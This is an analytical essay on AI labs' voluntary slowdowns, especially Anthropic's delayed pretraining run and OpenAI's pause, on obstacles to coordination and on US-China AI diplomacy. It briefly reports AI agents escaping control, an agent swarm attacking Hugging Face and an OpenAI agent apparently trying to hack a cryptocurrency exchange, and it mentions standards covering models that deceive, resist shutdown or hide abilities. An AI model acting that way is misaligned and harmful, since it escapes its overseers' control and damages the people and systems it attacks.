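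Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no accident forced the delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay covers only that model's pretraining and that other research continues.

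The staff transfers may slow Anthropic more than the delay does. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) teams, which do much of the work of making models more capable. Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets dangerous capabilities back by two or three days. That estimate doesn't include the effect of the transfers, which don't end in January.

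Anthropic will also try out its 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and only to research aimed at making later models more capable. Anthropic could therefore use a new model for safety research immediately. The wait is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that Amodei suggests for a law.

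### What Amodei and Altman asked of everyone else

Altman criticised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. By the end of July 2026, he was saying that AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to adapt (Сизов, 2026, *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту*, in Ukrainian). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies. The letter was easy to endorse because it asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development and didn't ask any company to slow down first.

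In September Altman went further, telling staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down "alongside other leading labs", according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He made this conditional offer before Amodei's first essay came out.

In that essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

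Amodei then proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within days, as Karpf notes, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards, and said pacing didn't mean stopping (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought they were worth accepting to keep people confident that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

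He also warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands. In July he had suggested that some people who talk about AI safety want to concentrate power, perhaps subconsciously, and Сизов took this as a jab at a competitor. A company that suspects a rival of this is less likely to see the rival's slowdown as an invitation to slow down too.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast companies can develop AI. In OpenAI's essay of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, instead want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Altman wrote that he would rather never build superintelligence than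 give up human control of the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to commit to this.

### How each company responded

**Anthropic**, OpenAI's closest rival at the time, seems to have carried on much as before when OpenAI paused in September. It released new Claude models in November, roughly the usual two to three months after the previous ones, and completed a stock market listing that raised $81 billion. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is too coarse to show changes over a few weeks, but it gives no sign that Anthropic matched OpenAI's pause.

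When Anthropic postponed a training run two months later, Amodei gave Anthropic's own standards as the reason. OpenAI's accident had clearly influenced him, since he cited it in September, and it may be part of why Anthropic slowed down. But there is little reason to think that Anthropic was following OpenAI's pause.

OpenAI published an essay supporting limits on the day Anthropic announced its delay, but the pause Altman pointed to was the one OpenAI had taken in September. The essay may not have been a reply to Anthropic, since it came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and was probably written before that morning. OpenAI has matched Anthropic in its public statements, but five days after the announcement it is too early to tell whether OpenAI will postpone any training.

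**Google DeepMind** also offered support but kept releasing models. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei most wants to slow, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Google DeepMind therefore seems to have ignored its rivals' restraint. Showing that it exploited that restraint would require evidence that it moved faster because OpenAI had stopped, and Kavukcuoglu instead credited AI's help with the work.

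Musk's support in September is weak evidence of what **xAI** would do with its own training runs, because he also signed the 2023 letter while he was starting the company.

Meta's response is even harder to interpret, because it was reportedly planning to keep its next models closed well before the slowdowns. If it now released less, that could easily be unrelated to them.

**Moonshot** launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about three months after K3, which had come about three months after K2.6. If Moonshot had been rushing to exploit OpenAI's pause, it would probably have departed from that schedule. It must also have done most of the training before OpenAI announced its second pause on 25 September.

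**Alibaba** launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. It probably started work on the model long before September, and it had kept its best models closed since 2024, so neither the launch nor the decision to withhold the weights looks like a response. Both Chinese launches came before anyone outside Anthropic was likely to know about its delay.

On this evidence, most rivals ignored the slowdowns. No rival clearly exploited a pause, though they had little to exploit because ChatGPT and Claude stayed on sale throughout. Competitors had a better opportunity when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since some customers may have been waiting for it.

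Amodei expects rivals to match good practices over a longer period. In the second essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that some candidates praise a practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of the practice's importance. Even if this approach works, it suits practices such as outside evaluation, which a company can adopt without falling behind. It probably does much less to make a rival postpone its next model.

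### Why it is hard to match a slowdown

**Antitrust law** gives companies a reason not to negotiate with each other. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their next models could look like such a restriction. Arguing that the agreement protects the public may not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

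A company can lawfully slow down alone, and a rival can lawfully decide to do the same after reading about it. Conditional offers carry more legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, an advertising company that had used a call with investors to tell its main rival the terms on which it would end a price war. Offering to slow down if a rival does too makes restraint much safer in the stag hunt, but a company's lawyers may therefore prefer an unconditional promise or none at all. Antitrust law generally still protects companies that lobby together for a law.

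Developers have also **not agreed on what to limit**. In October, Altman presented staff with three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would struggle to get all the frontier developers to agree. Agreement may be difficult because the November essays propose different kinds of limit. Amodei's waiting periods limit speed, whereas Altman wants a ceiling on capability that rises as safety measures improve. A company could develop models quickly while staying under a ceiling, or wait 60 days between models and still exceed any ceiling. The two proposals overlap, though, because Amodei would also block models that reach certain levels of capability without better safeguards.

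OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. It also decided to publish how its own models' perplexity has changed, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

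Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and outsiders could check it by running the model on text it hadn't seen. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a conversion before comparing their models. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without improving its perplexity. A limit on perplexity would therefore mostly restrict pretraining, and companies could respond by putting more work into later stages of training. OpenAI's proposal also doesn't yet set thresholds or explain how a company would pass the safety check at each one.

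**Outsiders usually can't check a slowdown**, because a training run that hasn't started leaves no traces on other people's computers. They can sometimes detect an escaped agent, which does leave such traces. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

Embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem. Someone with an employee's access could see whether Anthropic had begun pretraining and what it was using its chips for. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in mid-November. For rivals to rely on them, evaluators would need permission to publicly confirm a pause, and the other companies would need evaluators too.

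**Stock market pressure** is the obstacle with the least evidence so far. A listed company might fear that its share price would fall if it delayed a product. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares opened about 7% higher that day and closed up 15.9%, according to Ortutay.

This doesn't prove that investors like caution. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts doubted them, but investors may have bought shares because of them. Anthropic also kept selling its current products during the delay, so it lost no immediate revenue. Shareholders would probably press Anthropic harder if it extended the delay until a competitor had a clearly better model.

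### Is Anthropic's delay genuine?

Some people doubt that Anthropic gave anything up, and some suspect that the delay fits its normal training cycle. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also found it suspicious that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress takes its seats.

The delay could also serve Anthropic, because an announcement about safety was useful publicity after the criticism around its listing. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, according to Nolan. Karpf had already argued in September that a company leading the race shouldn't set its pace, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

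The usual reply is that whistleblowers could expose such a public claim if it were false. Many Anthropic employees must know whether pretraining has started, and some joined the company because they care about safety. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, investors could also sue over a knowingly false statement that affected its share price. The commenter Afterimage adds that faking a pause now would sacrifice the company's reputation for very little gain, but makes an exception for the last few months before superintelligence. That exception is worrying because it covers the period when a rival would most need to trust a promise to slow down.

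These replies make it unlikely that Anthropic secretly started pretraining in November, but they don't show that it was ready to start then. An employee could truthfully confirm that the date had moved to January without knowing whether the data, chips and design would have been ready earlier. An evaluator with access to the original schedule could answer that question.

The staff transfers are a better example of a costly signal, an act that would hurt an insincere company. If the more than 100 people moved away from building models stay away, the company loses months of their work that it can't recover. In the same discussion, RogerDearnaley also gives more weight to the transfers and the new security work than to the delay alone. The delay was probably a modest but genuine sacrifice, made easier because it also helped Anthropic's reputation.

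### What a few weeks can show

A rival's public statements appear within hours, and outsiders can usually see within weeks whether it has cut prices or started recruiting a competitor's staff. Its training decisions take much longer to become visible. If Google DeepMind had responded to Anthropic by starting a training run ahead of schedule on 1 December, the resulting model might not have appeared until well into 2027. If it had quietly postponed a run instead, outsiders would have noticed only that a model was late, and only if they knew the original date.

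Launches during a pause are also poor evidence that rivals are exploiting it, because launches are frequent anyway. If five rivals each release a major model every three months, on unrelated schedules, each has about an even chance of a release in any six-week period. The chance of at least one release in that period is then about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), even if none of the rivals is responding to the pause.

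Internal plans showing that a company had moved a launch forward would be more convincing evidence of exploitation, as would a sudden transfer of chips from serving customers to training. More convincing evidence of matching would be a company that postponed its own run, gave Anthropic's delay as a reason and let an evaluator confirm the postponement. Anthropic has to decide in January whether to start pretraining or extend the delay, and it won't know whether any of its competitors slowed down unless they have let someone check by then.

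## What Beijing and Washington have said and done

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a call to slow down, on Saturday, 12 September 2026. By the end of Monday, China's foreign ministry, a Chinese state newspaper and President Trump had all criticised it or played it down.

### Beijing's reply to the September essay

Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presents this as a response to the American chief executives who wanted to slow AI down. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, presents it as a response to Amodei's wish to hold back Chinese AI. Both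 descriptions are fair, because Amodei's essay asked companies to slow down and Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China.

Only Guo's words about fear-mongering apply to the case for slowing down, and in them Guo objects to its tone. Guo does not say in either report that a slower pace would be a mistake or that China would refuse one.

The state-run Global Times was more specific, saying in an editorial that the essay seemed to be about global security but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The next day it interviewed three Chinese researchers. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises their views. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation on pacing while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed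 out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. In Stan's account, none of the three argued that AI was safe enough to develop at full speed.

The target of the commerce ministry's criticism is less clear. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The Associated Press connects the ministry's complaints to a different dispute, in which the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of malicious distillation. The ministry called that accusation groundless. The two reports may describe separate remarks, but the ministry does not object to a slower pace in either report.

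Beijing mostly objected to Washington's chip restrictions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power.

China might not slow down even if the restrictions went away. No Chinese official offered that exchange, and a government that wouldn't slow down anyway could use the restrictions as an excuse. In July, Beijing showed no more interest in slowing down after the employees' letter, whose main request was for pacing tools rather than chip controls.

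### What Chinese officials have said about losing control

On 17 July, two months before Guo's remarks, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", one of the fears behind the essay. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has collected many such statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes these:

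| Date | Who | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN | Humanity must be able to press a stop button at critical moments |
| October 2023 | Foreign ministry | China supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN |
| November 2024 | Xi, with President Biden | AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier | "Reckless competition" between countries would be an obvious danger that people ignore |
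| July 2025 | Li Qiang, premier | Countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible |
| September 2026 | TC260, a standards body | AI's self-improvement might outrun human expectations and control |

MIRI chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, so the list isn't a fair sample of what officials say about AI. It does show that the concern predates the current American debate.

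The last entry is the most informative. TC260 writes the technical standards that Chinese developers follow, so its main readers are Chinese companies and regulators, and it has less reason than a diplomat to say what foreigners want to hear. Its framework covers models that deceive people, resist being shut down or hide their abilities during tests, and also describes recursive self-improvement. TC260 published the framework in the same month that the foreign ministry complained of fear-mongering.

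Even so, none of these statements proposes training models more slowly. When Chinese officials talk about governing AI, they usually mean international rules, emergency planning and a fair share of the technology for poorer countries.

Li proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and Xi launched it in July 2026. Hajdari reports that 29 countries founded it, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and urged members to embrace open-source AI. For now the organisation is mostly a way to spread AI and to give China and its partners more say over the rules, though it could one day host talks on limits.

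### Rules that already delay Chinese companies

Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company has to test its model, file the results and wait for the country's internet regulator to accept them. The regulator built a compulsory register of recommendation algorithms in 2022 and then adapted it for generative AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank.

Under TC260's February 2024 standard, a company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer. Most of the risks on TC260's list concern forbidden, discriminatory or unlawful content, so a model could pass while being very good at hacking.

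There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how long approval takes. Baidu showed its ERNIE Bot to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everybody at the end of August, after the regulator approved it. The regulator caused only part of that wait of more than five months, because the rules took effect only in mid-August and Baidu was still improving the product. In 2023, 64 services were registered, and another 238 followed in 2024. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

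Like withholding a finished model, these rules delay a launch but not the next training run. Hajdari adds that the reviews don't cover changes made after release.

China's rules delayed its own AI companies for years, while the United States, its main rival, imposed no such delay. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but they didn't need permission to release anything, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China could keep this up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so they couldn't take the customers who were waiting.

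Beijing softened its planned AI rules when it found itself behind, which is more worrying for anyone hoping for mutual restraint. The regulator's first draft, in April 2023, required the data and outputs of every model to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, the Chinese economy was weak, and companies and scholars pushed back. Beijing adopted a much milder version in July and put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

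The Carnegie Endowment sees this as part of a cycle. Chinese leaders tighten control over companies when they think the country's technology is strong, as they did between 2020 and 2022, and loosen it when they think the technology is weak, to help companies grow. If this is right, an American slowdown that let China catch up might lead Beijing to regulate more strictly, which would slow Chinese companies without any agreement.

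It would be unwise to rely on this pattern, which comes from only a few turns of the cycle. Also, when leaders became more confident after DeepSeek-R1, the early controls mostly protected Chinese AI from foreigners. Provincial officials screened DeepSeek's potential investors and some employees reportedly handed in their passports, but neither measure delays the training of DeepSeek's models.

### AI Plus and superintelligence

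China's leaders may also care less than American companies do about being first to superintelligence. Their main programme, AI Plus, aims to spread existing AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. As of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described it as less a detailed plan than a rallying cry that local officials turn into their own targets. Officials in Liaoning, a heavy-industry province, want an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, for example.

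Beijing has been willing to take some steps that could slow its own AI programme. Sheehan explains in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that the AI Plus plan also calls for assessments of the risk to employment. In a case that Beijing's labour bureau publicised, an arbitrator ruled that a company can't dismiss someone just because AI can now do the job. Sheehan guesses that the authorities want to slow the transition to give themselves more time.

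Sheehan also asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They ranked the risk to jobs sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026. Sheehan stresses that the survey is tiny, but it is consistent with the official documents. Chinese leaders seem willing to slow AI down when they fear unrest at home. An American pause would not increase that fear, though a serious accident in China might.

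Beijing most likely wants Chinese models to stay close to the frontier but hasn't made superintelligence a national goal. The evidence that it isn't racing to superintelligence is fairly good. Its AI Plus plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it turned away American H200 chips that Chinese developers wanted. But a plan to use AI everywhere still requires good models, and a government doesn't have to order its companies to pursue AGI when some, such as DeepSeek, already do. A secret state project also wouldn't appear in a public plan.

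### The September summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The announcements do not limit what either country may develop.

The first session had already taken place during trade talks earlier that week. China's commerce ministry says the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations and is led by the vice premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who also negotiate tariffs. This could help, since they are senior enough to make concessions and could in principle trade chips for restraint. But a quarrel over trade could also stop the talks on safety. Talks involving specialists haven't done much better, though. In May 2024 the Biden administration sent technical experts to talks in Geneva, China sent mostly diplomats, and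 the talks stalled.

The governments published slightly different versions of what they had agreed, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House version has "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version has "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

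The incident channel's vagueness is a more serious problem. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

Beijing seems to have wanted more detail. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out what the next session might cover. The two countries would define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that failed to report one. Those consequences would apply to China too, so this is more than a request for American information.

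The channel could make a pause more likely by changing what each government believes about the danger, though neither country can use it to find out whether the other has paused. If AI agents escaped from OpenAI, Beijing would hear about it from Washington as well as the press, and might take the next warning more seriously. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saying that working-level contacts like these could make stability between the countries more durable. The AP still found no major breakthroughs.

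### What happened in November

The commerce ministry had said the next session would take place by the end of November. On 6 November, He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about new American trade restrictions in a call (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026)). The United States tightened its chip rules on 16 November. A foreign ministry spokesperson, asked that day about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive groups (China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

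In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. Testing was the most promising agenda item for slowing down, because thorough testing takes time and both countries would be doing it.

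Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi again asked for coordination on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The news aggregator BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

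The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua didn't mention this in its account of the meeting. Bessent may have made a general remark sound like an agreement, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicize one. Either way, the principle would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without affecting how quickly anyone trains a model.

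It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met by its first deadline, in November. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session or any result on testing. The leaders may have treated their own meeting as the November exchange, or the officials may have met privately. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which the Chinese news site Caixin published on 24 November, still described the session as set for that month. It argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

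### How Washington treated its own companies' restraint

Trump first reacted to Amodei's essay by saying that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Associated Press reported on 14 September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump's tone then changed somewhat. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). He was less flexible in Shenzhen, where he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed any form of robust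 regulation, Bloomberg reported. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's request the same day.

Taken literally, the November condition would allow a substantial slowdown. If half of Chinese progress depends on American models, a year at half speed would still leave the United States with one month of a four-month lead. The September condition, that the country should preserve its leadership, is harder to satisfy because any narrowing of the lead might violate it. Trump hasn't said how he would measure either condition.

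Bessent was more relaxed about companies that slow down voluntarily. In a television interview on 21 September, reported in 信報's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face and said that laboratories can slow down whenever they like. The administration didn't punish OpenAI or Anthropic for pausing, or ask anyone else to join them. But in November Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

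The administration has been less receptive to making everyone slow down. After Amodei set out a proposed law on 30 November, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios' *AI leaders beg*, 2026), meaning that a leading company was seeking rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei has a commercial interest in such rules, as any leader does, but that doesn't settle whether they would reduce the danger. Waiting periods for the most advanced models would apply first to companies like his.

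This makes a pause by an American company difficult for Beijing to interpret. In November, Beijing saw an American government that tightened its chip controls, rejected robust regulation and described its lead as a defence, and then one company that put off a training run. It would be strange for Chinese officials to read that as an American offer to slow down.

### Cheap and costly signals

Most of the evidence so far consists of speeches, which reveal less than signals that require a sacrifice. How much a signal reveals depends on how much more likely a sincere government is to send it than an insincere one.

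Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing would match a real American slowdown. Almost any government would give a speech about keeping AI under human control, so assume that a government willing to match the slowdown would give one 95% of the time and an unwilling government 90%. Hearing the speech should raise the observer's estimate only from 30% to 31%. Suppose instead that Beijing let foreign inspectors confirm that a Chinese company had postponed a training run. If a willing government would do this 30% of the time and an unwilling one 3%, the inspection should raise the estimate from 30% to 81%.

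With these invented numbers, if Beijing doesn't invite inspectors, the estimate should fall only from 30% to 24%, because most willing governments wouldn't have invited them either.

A government can sacrifice a lot by taking an action, yet the action can still show little about restraint if the government had another reason to take it. The table applies this to what Beijing and Washington have done.

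| Act | Main cost | What it suggests about slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's warnings about loss of control | Almost none | Very little |
| China's registration and testing rules | Time before public launches | Little, since they mainly serve political control |
| China turning away H200 chips | Computing power | China isn't going as fast as it could, but it wants independence more than restraint |
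| Agreeing to an incident channel | Small until someone uses it | A little |
| Trump accepting guardrails in principle | Almost none | Very little |
| America's November chip rule | Lost sales and Chinese goodwill | Washington wants to keep its lead |

The American chip rule is the clearest costly signal in the table, and it points away from mutual restraint. Beijing hasn't sent a costly signal in favour of restraint, but it could do so by using the incident channel to report that a Chinese model had escaped. Such a report would embarrass a national champion and give the United States useful information, so a government that only wanted to look responsible would avoid making it.

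### Unwilling, willing as an equal, or undecided

Beijing may be unwilling to slow down. It has never named a limit it would accept on training, it relaxed its own rules when it was behind, and it encourages companies to publish powerful models. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said how valuable AI is for competing with each other. If Beijing is unwilling, its talk of human control makes China look like the responsible power without requiring it to give anything up. But that doesn't explain so well why TC260 would warn Chinese developers about self-improving AI in a technical framework, or why Beijing would propose consequences for failing to report an incident.

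Others would say that China is willing to slow down if Washington treats it as an equal. Beijing complains mostly about chips and exclusive groups, and Xi came back to respect, fairness and reciprocity in his Shenzhen remarks. But equal treatment might include access to the best American chips, which would also help China race. Washington could test this view by offering to suspend one restriction in return for a pause that inspectors could confirm. If Beijing refused even to discuss the terms, it would be much harder to believe that the restrictions were the main obstacle.

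The evidence best fits a Chinese leadership that hasn't decided. The standards body writes about loss of control, the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI risks sooner, and the AI Plus planners want AI in every industry. Nobody has had to choose between these aims, because Washington hasn't made an offer that would force the choice. This is a judgement from public documents about a secretive government, so it could easily be wrong.

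During a pause of a few weeks or months, an undecided government and an unwilling one would both let their companies carry on. In a longer slowdown the difference matters a great deal, because an undecided government might still respond to a serious accident or a good offer. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. An agreed list of incidents that each country must report, with deadlines, would be better evidence that Beijing is open to restraint than another statement about human control.

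## What Chinese AI scientists have said, and what talks with Western researchers have agreed

If China's leaders haven't decided how they would respond to an American slowdown, their scientific advisers may influence the choice. Some of China's best-known AI scientists have warned for years that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and several have signed calls to stop developing the most dangerous systems. But on 2 December 2026, two days after Anthropic announced its delay, other senior advisers told a forum in Hong Kong that China shouldn't hold back its AI industry.

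### Seven prominent voices

Most of the remarks below come from three collections: MIRI's list of Chinese statements, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and the newsletter post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*

| Scientist | Position | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner, dean of Tsinghua University's College of AI | July 2024: "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" |
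| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, former president of Baidu | October 2023, with others: uncontrolled development could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" |
| Xue Lan | Head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, adviser to China's cabinet | April 2026: international efforts on AI are "fragmented" |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | April 2026: nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough |
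| Huang Tiejun | Professor at Peking University, chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI | 2024: in 20 years AI will be able to do anything humans can |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2024: safety and capabilities should advance equally |
| Zhang Bo | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI | 2022: "we have already lost control" of machines that are still rudimentary |

Yao and Zeng are the most worried about extinction. Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term. Xue talks more about institutions and misuse, and in January 2026 he listed malicious misuse first among three risks, according to China Daily (2026). But he shares some of Yao's fears, and in 2024 both helped write an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control.

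Huang has been more hopeful. In 2015 he wrote that a "superbrain" might be less narrow-minded than people and could help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he admitted that it might turn out to be a devil instead of an angel. Zhang Bo worried first about faults in existing systems, and in 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would use AI to create weapons. He has since warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means goals of its own. (He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has some incentive to stress the dangers.)

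Worry about AI doesn't always lead to support for slowing down. Huang signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. In a mid-2025 interview, he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI still hadn't released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. But he also said in that interview that when a spear is too sharp, people should build stronger shields rather than blunt it. His academy hasn't produced much safety research.

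Zhou calls his principle the "AI-45° Law", because a graph of safety against capabilities would be a line at 45 degrees. A laboratory that followed it literally would have to hold back its models whenever safety fell behind, which would amount to a conditional slowdown. But nobody has a common unit for measuring safety and capabilities, and Zhou mainly uses the idea to argue for more safety work. His laboratory has followed that advice by doing much of China's best research on dangerous capabilities.

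The seven also differ on who should set the limits. Zeng took his case to the UN. Zhang Bo wants international standards. He would use legal constraints and public scrutiny to deter deliberate misuse, and close supervision of research and development to prevent accidents.

Several of them have signed open letters. Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, and he and Zhang Ya-Qin signed that year's one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

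That is a more demanding request than a six-month pause. But it is for everyone to stop together, so a Chinese scientist could sign it and still think China should carry on if only one American company stopped.

### How Track II dialogues work

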